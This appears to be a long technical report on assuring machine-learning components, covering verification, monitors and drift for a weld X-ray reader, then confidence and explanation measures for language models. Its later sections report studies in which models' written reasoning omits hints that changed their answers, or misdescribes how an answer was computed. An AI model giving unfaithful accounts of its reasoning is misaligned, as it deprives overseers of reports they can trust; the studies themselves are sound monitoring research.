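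Training a network to be easier to verify usually makes it less accurate. The competition included networks trained this way to sort small photographs into ten classes. One was right on 84% of the photographs, and a tool could prove that it stayed right on 66% when every pixel changed by up to two grey levels. For a version trained to withstand changes of up to eight levels, those figures were 57% and 35%. Ordinary networks are right on over 95% of the same photographs. A weld plant could not accept such a loss of accuracy to get a proof.

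### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can be used on networks that are too large or complicated for these tools, because it needs only the model's outputs. Software makes many copies of a film, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs the model on each copy and takes the majority answer. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved the least the film would have to change to alter that majority.

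Suppose the model answers "defect" for a share p of all possible noisy copies. In the worst case, the images it calls defective and those it calls sound lie on either side of a flat boundary, at a distance R from the film. Only noise in the direction of the boundary then matters. That noise follows a normal distribution, so p = Φ(R/σ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For a model with two possible answers, this gives

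$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the inverse normal is 2.33 and R is about 0.58. No change smaller than this can alter the majority answer. If 299 noisy copies all get the same answer, the developers can use the earlier formula for test sizes to show with 95% confidence that p is at least 0.99. Ten times as many copies, all with the same answer, would raise R only to 0.77.

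The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. A single pixel could therefore change by 0.58, or 148 grey levels, and stay within the guarantee. But if every pixel in a film of 1,000 by 1,000 changes equally, each can change by only 0.00058, about a seventh of one grey level. Lightening the whole film by one grey level, which nobody would notice, is a change of 3.9, well outside the guarantee. The model may still handle that change well, but the method cannot prove it.

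The guarantee also applies only to the majority answer on noisy copies, not to the original model's answer. A σ of 0.25 equals 64 grey levels, enough noise to hide a faint pore. The developers would need to train the model on noisy films and then measure its miss rate again.

### Whether the proofs cover changes that happen

Critics of this kind of proof object that the small mathematical disturbances it covers are unlike the changes that occur in service. For example, a new digitiser may lighten the whole film by 20 grey levels, sharpen the edges and add faint stripes. A proof that covers only independent changes of one grey level per pixel does not apply to these changes.

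Verification can cover larger changes if the property describes how the image really changes. In the two-neuron example, the property failed when each darkness could vary independently by 0.2. But a change in the digitiser's lighting might shift both by the same amount, t, so that

$$z=(0.8+t)-2(0.2+t)=0.4-t$$

For any t between −0.2 and 0.2, z is at least 0.2 and the network flags the film. The same idea works for a whole image because the tool then has to handle only one unknown number instead of a million.

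Researchers have applied such proofs to more complicated changes. In the competition's shear problems, a second network distorts a handwritten digit according to a few numbers, and the tool lets those numbers vary. The proof covers only distortions that the second network can produce, so somebody has to check that they resemble real distortions. Even when the kind of change is realistic, the amount tested can be very small. The camera-movement problems involve shifts of around a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of about 0.00025°, much less than a camera on a moving robot would undergo.

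The MLEAP consortium likewise tested its crater model against disturbances specific to space, such as flares and radiation, and noted that a formal proof requires a mathematical model of the disturbance. At the end of the project, EASA concluded that formal methods can be used to check stability but are still difficult to apply to large networks. The 2026 results suggest that network size has become less of an obstacle. It is still hard to write a property that matches conditions in the plant, and some changes, such as a new welding technique, have no convenient formula, so testing them requires real films.

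The consortium also used these methods for a less demanding task, checking training labels. It measured how much each training example could change before the model's answer changed. Among the unusual results for a heartbeat classifier, it found a wrongly labelled recording. A weld team could check its labels in the same way.

For the weld reader, film density is the best candidate for a proof, because a longer exposure darkens the whole film in roughly the same proportion. The developers could take the 299 defective films from an ordinary test and use a tool to try to prove that the model would flag each one at every density from 2.0 to 4.0. Suppose the tool proves this for 280 films, finds a density at which the model would clear the weld for 4, and times out on 15. If only the 4 count as misses, the result supports, with 95% confidence, a miss rate of at most about 3% at the worst density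 for each flaw. If the timeouts count too, that limit rises to about 9%. An assessor should use the higher figure until the developers have resolved the timeouts, perhaps by dividing the density range into narrower bands.

A test at four densities could have missed all four failures. If the failures all occur above a density of 3.8, the plant can lower the upper limit of its operating domain to 3.8 and refer darker films to the radiographer.

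## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and changes after deployment

The plant can refer films with a density above 3.8 because ordinary software can measure density. It cannot write such a rule for a change it did not expect, and the model's own score may not reveal the change. Sites therefore add a runtime monitor, a separate mechanism that checks the ML component during use and triggers a fallback when it detects signs of a problem.

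### High confidence on unfamiliar inputs

A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns only the features that separate them. It may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat or a dog, because an aeroplane can happen to have some of those features (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*).

The mathematics of most image networks also makes them overconfident on inputs far from the training data. Their neurons output zero or a weighted sum, whichever is larger, so z is a linear function of the input within each region of possible inputs. An input moving away from the training data in almost any direction eventually enters an unbounded region where z keeps growing. The two-neuron network in the previous section gives a z of 0.4 and a score of 0.60 for a spot of darkness 0.8 in metal of darkness 0.2. Multiplying both darkness values by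 ten raises z to 4 and the score to 0.98. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that confidence approaches 100% in this way for nearly all such networks, and that temperature scaling cannot prevent it. The theorem does not apply directly to images because pixel values have a fixed range, and the darkness of 8 in this example exceeds the maximum of 1.

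### The main kinds of detector

Out-of-distribution detection means identifying inputs unlike the training data. A detector gives each input a familiarity score. Developers usually set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, which they can do without any unfamiliar images. They then test the detector on images from other sources and report the AUC and the share of unfamiliar images that pass at that threshold.

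**Score-based detectors** use the model's own output. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) treats a low probability for the predicted class as a warning that the input may be misclassified or unfamiliar. This method needs almost no extra computation, but it cannot detect confident mistakes, and it raises alarms on ordinary X-ray films that are hard to read.

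**Distance-based detectors** use the values inside the network, often from the layer just before the output. From the training images, developers calculate the average μ of these values for each class and a matrix Σ that describes how they vary. The Mahalanobis distance of a new image with values v is

$$d^2=\min_c\,(v-\mu_c)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(v-\mu_c)$$

Suppose the training films have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another. (All the weld numbers in this section are invented.) A film that lies 0.5 from the average in the first direction adds 0.25 to d², while the same distance in the second adds 25. The detector therefore gives little weight to differences in directions where the training films already vary a lot.

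**Reconstruction detectors** compress an image into a few numbers, rebuild it and measure the error. A network trained only on familiar images should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. *AdverX-Ray* (2025) applies a related network to images from unfamiliar X-ray machines. A simpler version measures how much of the classifier's internal values cannot be explained by the main patterns in the training data.

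**Ensemble detectors** treat disagreement between several networks as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement shrinks as developers add ordinary training data, even though unfamiliar inputs remain just as possible.

### Benchmark results

In *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) compared 23 detectors on ordinary photographs, medical images and industrial images of food products. Their detector, PRISM, combines a distance with a reconstruction-type error and uses several layers of the network. The table gives the average AUC, where guessing would score 0.5.

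| Detector | Photographs | Medical | Industrial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.815 | 0.578 | 0.731 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.808 | 0.835 | 0.953 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 0.860 | 0.755 | 0.925 |
| Unexplained remainder | 0.742 | 0.854 | 0.862 |
| PRISM | 0.904 | 0.949 | 0.966 |

The detectors' rankings varied widely between fields. One detector that needs examples of unfamiliar images for tuning averaged 0.984 on the medical tasks but only 0.544 on ImageNet photographs. Even PRISM accepted an average of 24% of unfamiliar images in the main tests when its threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

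Averages like these also combine results for images that are obviously unfamiliar with results for images that differ only subtly from familiar ones. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) describes a detector for which the familiar images were photographs in 100 classes. The detector classified 0.01% of handwritten digits as familiar, but 60% of photographs from a similar collection with different classes.

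Subtle changes matter most to a plant, and detectors can do worse than chance on them. *CURE-OOD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) grouped CT scans from 2,366 cancer patients by scanner settings, such as slices 2.5 mm thick instead of 2 mm. Models that predicted survival were generally less accurate when the scanner setting changed. Five common detectors had average AUCs between 0.41 and 0.49, so they tended to rate the changed scans as more familiar than the ordinary ones. These detectors were designed for classifiers, which may explain part of the failure. The scanner changes are still the closest published parallel to a plant installing a new film digitiser.

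Detectors also miss some foreign objects more easily than others. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), Anthony, Liang and colleagues tested 40 detectors on X-rays, skin photographs and industrial images. In a model trained on reddish skin lesions, the Mahalanobis detector's AUC was 31.5% higher for red ink marks than for black ones. The Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to directions in which the training images vary widely, and the colour differences lay mostly in those directions. A detector for weld films might likewise notice a dark stain that resembles a pore but overlook a pale scratch.

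### Why no detector works for every shift

The earlier comparison of two plants also applies to detectors. Suppose the plants have identical training films, none of which shows a faint grey band. At one plant the band is a rare but normal effect of film processing, and at the other it appears only when the digitiser is failing. Any detector built from those films will treat the band the same way at both plants, so it will be wrong at one of them.

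Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved impossibility theorems for detecting unfamiliar inputs and concluded that nobody should expect a universal detector. One obstacle is overlap, where the same image could come from either the familiar or the unfamiliar source. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that detection can be impossible even without overlap, however many familiar examples the developer collects. They also proved that it becomes possible if every unfamiliar input lies at least some fixed distance from all the familiar ones. This fits the benchmark results, where handwritten digits are easy to detect but inputs that closely resemble the familiar ones are not. Developers therefore have to specify which changes a detector is meant to catch and test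 it on those.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should detect the model's errors, and that detecting unfamiliar inputs is a poor substitute. When they doubled the brightness of some small photographs, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. A monitor that rejected all the brightened images would discard four correct predictions for every wrong one.

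They also simulated a perfect detector, which rejected every unfamiliar image and accepted every familiar one. In most tests with new classes of object, it let through more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. It let through a larger share of errors when the unfamiliar images were distorted versions of familiar ones. The best monitor for finding unfamiliar images was not always the best for finding errors.

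This argument is right that a plant should judge a monitor by the share of the model's missed defects it would have stopped. A high AUC for unfamiliarity does not measure this. But an error-based test needs films with confirmed answers, and a plant has none for a change it has not yet encountered. An unfamiliarity detector is still worth having for such changes, as one of several safeguards.

### Building a runtime monitor

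Adelard distinguishes monitors of the environment, which check inputs, from monitors of the model's internal state and monitors of its behaviour. A weld reader could combine them as follows:

1. **Input checks.** Conventional software reads the digitiser's serial number, the resolution and the film density, and refers any film outside the tested ranges.
2. **Familiarity detector.** A film that scores below the detector's threshold goes to the radiographer.
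3. **Limits on outputs.** The model can only clear or refer a film. Software suspends it if it clears an implausible share, such as all 400 films in a week.
4. **Independent channel.** A simple program with no trained parts measures dark spots and refers any above a set size. Ultrasonic inspection provides a further check that does not use the film at all.
5. **Fallback.** The radiographer reads every referred film, and all films while the model is suspended.
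6. **Recovery.** A named engineer returns the model to service only after finding the cause and running a set of test films.

The fallback has to be a person because no conventional program can do the model's whole job. Simple checks can also be too strict, since a narrow safe range is easy to monitor but leaves few cases where the model is useful.

Adelard advises against relying heavily on detectors of unfamiliar inputs. These detectors depend on the same training data as the model, so a gap in the data can weaken both. Adelard also warns against using a model's internal confidence value in reliability calculations. The serial-number check uses neither the training data nor the confidence value, which is a good reason to put it first.

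### How a monitor changes the risk

Suppose 1,000 of the plant's 20,000 films a year are unlike the training films. Ten of them show a defect, and the model misses four of the ten. It misses 1% of the 190 defects on familiar films, or 1.9 a year. The detector catches 90% of the unusual films and also refers 5% of the familiar ones.

| Detector | Defects cleared a year | Defects past ultrasound a year |
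|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9 | 0.59 |
| Catches 90% of the four | 2.2 | 0.22 |
| Catches half of the four | 3.8 | 0.38 |
| Catches none of the four | 5.8 | 0.58 |

All three detectors in the table can have the same 90% detection rate. At that rate, 100 unusual films pass undetected. Nearly all of them would normally show sound welds, but they could include every film that the model misreads. This is likely if the detector uses the model's own internal values, because neither can detect a faint crack that leaves no trace in those values. The plant's limit is 0.2 defects a year past both inspections, and even with the best detector here, slightly more than that would get through.

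The detector would refer about 1,850 films a year, of which 900 would be unusual. If only 100 films a year were unusual, it would refer about 1,085, and only one in 12 of those would be unusual. The radiographer would then be more likely to dismiss flags too quickly.

### Slow change

Data drift is a gradual change in a model's inputs. Adelard lists causes ranging from new ways of running a plant to ageing sensors. It also says that training data that closely match current conditions can make a model more accurate now but more vulnerable to drift.

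A common drift test compares recent inputs with a reference set. For film density, for example, it calculates the share of films below each value in both sets and takes the largest gap between the two shares. With 5,000 reference films and 400 from the past week, a gap above about 0.07 would occur by chance one week in twenty. If 30% of the reference films but 40% of this week's have a density below 2.5, the largest gap is at least 0.10 and the test raises an alarm. A weekly test would also raise two or three false alarms a year for each quantity tracked, so a plant that tracks ten quantities needs a stricter limit.

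Such a test shows that the films have changed, but not whether the model has got worse. The number of flagged films is also a poor guide to the model's performance. The model normally flags about 24 films a week, four of which show defects. If it stopped detecting defects altogether, it would still flag about 20, well within normal variation.

True answers are therefore essential, but they arrive late and unevenly. Repairs soon show whether a flagged weld was defective, but a cleared weld may go unexamined until it leaks. If the plant used only the answers for flagged welds, it could measure false alarms but not misses.

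Ultrasonic inspection is the best way to find out whether cleared welds have defects. At a 1% miss rate, it should find about 1.8 missed defects a year, and five or more in only about 4% of years. Finding five in a year is therefore a sensible trigger for an investigation, but it is slow, because even if the miss rate doubled, the plant would have only a 29% chance of reaching the trigger within a year.

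The plant can get information sooner from rereading a sample of cleared films if it includes more films with scores near the threshold and more from any new equipment. It can then weight the results to allow for the uneven sampling. The sample should also include some random films with very low scores, because films the model wrongly cleared with high confidence will be among them.

### Updating the estimates by situation

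A single running miss rate can hide a serious problem in one set of conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, keep a separate estimate for each situation, such as fog at dawn or dusk. If a model has found r objects and missed f in a situation, the estimated detection rate and its uncertainty are

$$\text{rate}=\frac{r+1}{r+f+2},\qquad \text{uncertainty}=\frac{2}{r+f+2}$$

This method was applied to a network that detects people in road scenes. The network found 65% of them across all conditions. In fog at dawn or dusk it found 5 of 22, which gives an estimated detection rate of 25% with an uncertainty of 0.083, compared with 0.0005 for clear days. If the system puts the probability of fog at 80%, it adds 0.8 of each result to the fog count and divides the remaining 0.2 among the other situations.

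The method doesn't cover situations that nobody listed, and the number of situations multiplies with each added condition. It also gives old results as much weight as new ones, so a long good record can hide a recent decline. A plant could reduce this problem by starting a new count after every known change.

Suppose the weld model has found 594 of 598 confirmed defects with the old digitiser and 30 of 34 with a new one. The pooled estimate of its detection rate is 98.6%, which looks only slightly low. The separate estimates are 99.2% for the old digitiser and 86.1% for the new one, and an engineer who saw the estimate for the new one would stop using the model on its films.

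### Revalidation and planned changes

After retraining, Adelard expects developers to repeat the hazard analysis as well as the tests if new kinds of error appear. For the weld reader, they would need to:

- test the new model on defective films that nobody used in developing it, and list every defect that the old model found and the new one misses
- reset the referral threshold and recheck the calibration of the scores
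- repeat the searches for shortcuts and the robustness tests
- rebuild and retest any detector that uses the model's internal values, because those values have changed
- check that radiographers can still catch the new model's mistakes

Normally, a significant change to a medical device in the US requires a new submission to the FDA. Since December 2022, US law has let makers get some changes authorised in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan for review with the device. The FDA's final guidance for AI devices, from December 2024, recommends that a plan have three parts. A description lists the specific changes, such as retraining on images from another scanner. A protocol sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests and their pass marks, and how the maker will release the update and inform users. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes,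 separately and together.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release a listed change without a new submission if it passes every test in the protocol. The plan does not cover an update that fails, or one that would give the device a new intended use. Its main strength is that the maker must set the pass marks before seeing any results. A weld plant could put similar terms in its safety case. For example, it could require a retrained model to find all of 299 new defective films and every large crack that the old model found.

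### Replacing the digitiser

If the plant buys a new digitiser, the trained model stays the same, but its evidence came from the old machine's images. The serial-number check should therefore refer every film from the new machine to the radiographer from the first day. Anthony and colleagues note that a change of device, unlike a stray ink mark, shows up in an image's records, so the plant doesn't need a learned detector to find it. The radiographer would have to read about 80 films a day, so the plant should keep the old digitiser running until the checks are finished.

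Those checks can be quick because the plant can put archived films through both digitisers. The confirmed finding for each weld stays valid, so nobody has to wait for new defects. A hospital with a new X-ray machine cannot easily do the same, because it would have to X-ray past patients again.

The developers scan 299 archived defective films, none used in training, on both the old and new digitisers. The model misses one film on the old digitiser and nine on the new one, including that one. If the digitisers were equally good, the chance that all eight differing results would favour the old one would be 1 in 256. The unfamiliarity detector passes 93% of the new scans as familiar, close to its usual 95%, so it would have given almost no warning.

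The engineers find that the new machine renders dense areas darker. They scan a strip of known densities on both machines and write a conventional program that converts the new grey levels to the old ones. This avoids retraining, but they cannot use the same 299 films to prove that the conversion works, because they used those films to guide the repair. Instead, they rescan the 499 films that originally set the referral threshold, convert the scans, and take the second-lowest score as the new machine's threshold. The calibration of the scores also needs to be checked again, because a new scanner can disrupt it, as Roschewitz and colleagues found in mammography.

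If the new threshold refers too many sound welds, the developers will have to retrain the model and repeat all the tests. Otherwise, the plant can start clearing films from the new digitiser, counting its results separately. The plant should reread a larger share of the cleared films for the first few months, because it cannot tell from archived films how the new digitiser will behave as it ages.

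## Explanations and confidence from language models

The weld model can only clear a film or refer it, so the plant can compare each output with a confirmed result. Companies are now bringing language models into regulated work, and these models write free text. A language model learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. It writes an answer by choosing one token, adding it to the text and predicting again.

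Medical companies are furthest ahead in using language models. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* covers three medical products that use them. AutoImpression, from Philips, drafts the summary section of a radiology report. SmartGuideline answers doctors' questions from UK clinical guidelines, and OncoFlow extracts facts from cancer patients' records and matches them to recommended treatments. In nuclear power, Adelard lists possible uses such as drafting safety cases and summarising plant data in reply to operators' questions. It also expects off-the-shelf products to contain more and more code written by language models, so a plant could come to depend on a language model without its operator choosing to use one.

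Suppose a weld inspector asks a language model for the longest pore that the plant's procedure allows in a certain joint. (All the plant's numbers in this section are invented.) "3 mm", "three millimetres" and "pores up to 3 mm are acceptable" are all correct, so a tester cannot check the answer by comparing its text with one stored answer. Longer answers also contain many claims. If an answer makes 20 claims and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 82%. The wrong claims may look like the right ones. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a session in which Anthropic's Fable 5 gave accurate tables of results alongside three unsupported claims about the study's design, with no obvious change in tone.

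### Token probabilities and stated confidence

The simplest confidence measure uses the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it chose. Multiplying them gives the probability of that exact wording, which shrinks as the answer gets longer. Fifty tokens at 95% each give 8%. Developers can average over the tokens instead, but different wordings of the same answer still split the probability. If the model gives 45% to "3 mm", 45% to "three millimetres" and 10% to "2 mm", no wording gets more than 45%, although the two that mean the same thing total 90%.

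A high token probability can even be a sign that an answer is wrong. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same models with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out steps before it answers. In the smaller model, a high probability for the answer was a sign that it was right with reasoning off, but wrong with reasoning on.

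Many suppliers do not disclose token probabilities, so developers often ask the model how confident it is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, but only 79% of their answers were right. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones.

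Brier scores, where lower is better, vary widely among newer models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103. Guessing among the four options and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse.

Sánchez asked models from six companies 41 financial questions that required combining facts from several documents. The table covers only answers with a stated confidence of at least 90%.

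| Model | Documents available | Mean stated confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | Only the relevant ones | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | The whole collection | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Fable 5 | Only the relevant ones | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Fable 5 | The whole collection | 93.5% | 88.9% |

When given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence was at least 90% for all 123 of its answers, so a threshold at that level would have referred none of its mistakes. When the six models had the whole collection, 72% of their wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80% or more. A provisional rescoring lowered that figure to about 50%, because the original grading software had marked some correct answers wrong for their unexpected wording. A company testing its own system could easily make the same grading error.

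Poorly calibrated confidence can still help a reviewer decide what to check first. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra forecast its chances of resolving 87 open mathematical conjectures. Its forecasts ranked successes above failures with an AUC of 0.714.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models are overconfident partly because of how tests are scored. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. If the test deducted nine points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model had more than a 90% chance of being right. They propose changing the scoring of the main benchmarks, since developers optimise models to do well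 on them.

### Agreement between repeated answers

Developers can also ask a model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for measuring agreement in meaning instead of wording. The method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates the entropy of the groups.

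Suppose the inspector's software asks about the pore ten times. Six answers mean 3 mm, three mean 2 mm and one means that the procedure allows no pores at all. The semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6\log_2 0.6+0.3\log_2 0.3+0.1\log_2 0.1)\approx1.30\text{ bits}$$

The entropy would be zero if all ten answers meant the same, and 3.32 bits if all ten differed in meaning. The plant could choose a threshold using questions with known answers, and send the inspector to the written procedure whenever the entropy exceeded the threshold.

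This works for errors that vary from one sample to the next, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. It fails if the model repeats the same mistake. Suppose the plant cut the limit from 3 mm to 2 mm last year, but the model learned the old limit. All ten answers may then be 3 mm, and the entropy will be zero. Althoubi cites a 2025 experiment by Tan and colleagues in which semantic entropy detected inconsistent errors with an AUC of 0.88, but consistent errors with an AUC of 0.46, worse than guessing.

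Consistent errors may become a larger share of the remaining errors as models improve. In all ten of Althoubi's comparisons, turning reasoning on raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would match. On one set of mathematics problems, that chance rose from 30% to 49% for the larger model. Reasoning also made the models err less often, and voting among repeated answers remained about as useful overall. But a plant that uses a reasoning model should be less reassured when repeated answers agree.

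*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers to which the model had given a probability of at least 95%. It reports that agreement was almost useless for finding the wrong ones, with AUCs of 0.535 and 0.516 in two small models. A measure of how the remaining probability was spread over other tokens did better, at 0.686 and 0.732, but even the higher figure is modest. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a measure with an AUC of 0.732 will catch only about a third of the wrong answers when its threshold flags 10% of the right ones.

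Buying a second model from another company does not provide an independent check either. Sánchez found that the six companies' models tended to fail on the same questions. Among the questions that at least one model got wrong, the share that four or more models got wrong was 47% under the original scoring and 14% under the provisional rescoring.

### Deleting doubtful claims

Conformal prediction can set a threshold for deciding which claims to keep in a language model's answer. Suppose developers collect 99 typical questions. Software splits each of the model's answers into claims and scores each claim, for example by how often it recurs in repeated answers. Experts mark the false claims. The developers record the highest score of any false claim in each answer, sort the 99 results and take the 90th lowest as the threshold. In use, the software deletes every claim that scores at or below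 the threshold. If the new question is exchangeable with the 99, there is at least a 90% chance that no false claim remains.

The filter could achieve this by deleting almost everything, so developers must also report how many true claims it keeps. Deletion can also make good advice dangerous, for example if the filter keeps "the inspector may accept this pore" but deletes "unless it reaches the surface".

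According to *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), the guarantee can fail if users phrase their questions differently, or if the developer changes the model or the software that splits the answers. A supplier that updates its model without telling the plant would therefore invalidate the threshold.

### Whether written reasoning is faithful

A reasoning model's written steps look like an explanation. Researchers can test whether the steps are faithful by asking a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

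In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 models with 498 multiple-choice questions and found 10,276 switches. Young used two methods to measure how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and a separate process searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| Model | Acknowledged, judged by Claude | Acknowledged, phrases and panel |
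|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |
| All 12 models | 69.7% | 82.6% |

A supplier could choose whichever measure makes its model look best, so an assessor needs to know what counted as an acknowledgement. The wording of the hint also matters. A 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues found acknowledgement rates of 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Young's more explicit hints may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

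Claude judged that models acknowledged 79% of hints from a stolen answer key, 54% of hints from a professor, and 36% of hints saying they had given that answer before. Ordinary workplace influence is more like the professor's opinion than the stolen key. Many users would not see the acknowledgements anyway. A rough search for key phrases found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, it found them in 93% of the reasoning and none of the final answers.

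A model's written reasoning may also explain its answer less fully when the model looks information up. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a person's preferences, either in the user's message or in the result of a software tool. When a model's answer followed the preference, its reasoning was less likely to state the decision to do so if the information had come through the tool. This was true of all 15 models, with gaps ranging from 8 to 77 percentage points. A plant assistant would receive most of its information through tools.

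Medical studies raise similar doubts. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) removed single steps from the reasoning of commercial models and found that few were necessary. Removing a step improved accuracy more often than it reduced it. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that explanations of correct answers were often less faithful than those of incorrect ones, so a model's accuracy is not evidence that its explanations are faithful.

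Young also cites researchers who argue that written reasoning can help people monitor a model even if it is incomplete. They have a point, because reasoning that acknowledges an improper influence is a good reason to reject an answer, but the lack of an acknowledgement is much weaker evidence that the answer is free of such influence. Suppose a misleading note in a plant's files sways 100 of 1,000 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 70 of them. A reviewer who rejects only those 70 will still accept 30 answers that depend on the note.

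### Features and circuits inside the model

Researchers can also study the values inside the network. A feature is a pattern of activity that responds to something recognisable, such as a place name or a number ending in 6. A circuit is a chain of features that leads from the input to the output. Researchers can test a proposed circuit by suppressing or strengthening a feature and checking whether the output changes as they predicted.

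In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. The model described the school method of carrying the one when asked how it had reached 95, so its explanation was unfaithful to the computation the researchers had traced.

They also found a mechanism behind some fabricated answers. By default, the model tended to decline questions about people, but features for familiar names suppressed this tendency. The model could therefore invent an answer when a name was familiar but it had little other information about the person.

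These methods gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each trace also applied to only one prompt, and people had to decide what the features meant.

Methods that need less computation train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal values. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that estimate semantic entropy without repeated sampling. It also cites evidence that models encode whether a question has an answer even when they make one up. A probe might therefore catch some errors that stated confidence does not reveal, but it still needs testing on the plant's own questions.

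This work could serve as safety evidence because it does not depend on the model's account of itself, and because experiments on the features can disprove a proposed cause. However, a circuit found in one answer is weak evidence about the next, and failure to find a dangerous circuit does not show that none exists. An assessor could accept a tested circuit as evidence of why a particular error happened, but not as evidence that the model has no other way of making that error, because so many prompts remain unexplained. The plant would also need access to the weights, which many suppliers keep secret.

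### Lessons from the AI Airlock

The AI Airlock is the MHRA's regulatory sandbox for medical AI. Its pilot ran from April 2024 to March 2025, and a second phase ended in March 2026.

SmartGuideline uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in approved documents and the model writes an answer from them. Reviewers found no fabricated content in 436 of its answers, but found 23 cases in 436 answers from GPT-4o, a general model from 2024. Under the earlier formula for test sizes, finding no cases in 436 answers supports a fabrication rate below about 0.7%. A plant whose staff asked 20 questions a day could still receive up to 50 fabricated answers a year.

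Strict safeguards can also make a system less helpful. An early version of SmartGuideline gave no usable answer to 8.5% of questions. The later version reduced this to 1.1%, but it could still fail on a question about "referral criteria" while answering one about "signs that indicate need for referral" for the same condition. The MHRA treats a missing answer as no clinical risk. That may be fair for a doctor who can open the guideline, but an operator in an emergency may not have time to look elsewhere.

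Philips tested whether one language model could grade another's radiology summaries. Two radiologists agreed with 75% of its accuracy scores and 65% of its completeness scores. The grading model gave higher marks to summaries that included recommendations, even inappropriate ones. Developers who use a grading model therefore have to validate it as well, with enough expert-marked examples to reveal such biases.

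OncoFlow compared conventional text-processing rules with language models. The rules were easier to explain but performed poorly, while the best language model extracted clinical facts with up to 90% accuracy. In a survey of 16 clinicians, 75% called it extremely important to understand the AI's reasoning, and none wanted the system to leave out its uncertainty. The clinicians also reviewed explanations from SHAP and LIME. Their approval shows that the explanations seemed useful, but doesn't establish that the explanations were faithful to the model.

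The second phase included TORTUS, which writes clinical notes from consultations. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes two of its safeguards. One removed fabricated content effectively in both simulation and real use. The other, which blocked attempts to manipulate the model, worked well in simulation but made no significant difference in practice because real users were not trying to manipulate it. Other safeguards may therefore explain why content outside the product's stated purpose appeared in about 39% of real notes without active guardrails but 20% with them. Even 20% is a lot for a product whose legal classification depends on staying within its purpose.

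### Designs that depend less on the model

A citation written by the model is a weak safeguard, because the model can cite a real document that does not support the claim. Sánchez recommends "receipts", references that someone else can check against a stored file. For the inspector's question, ordinary software could confirm that a quoted sentence appears word for word in the current version of the procedure, but not that the sentence answers the question or that no exception on a later page applies.

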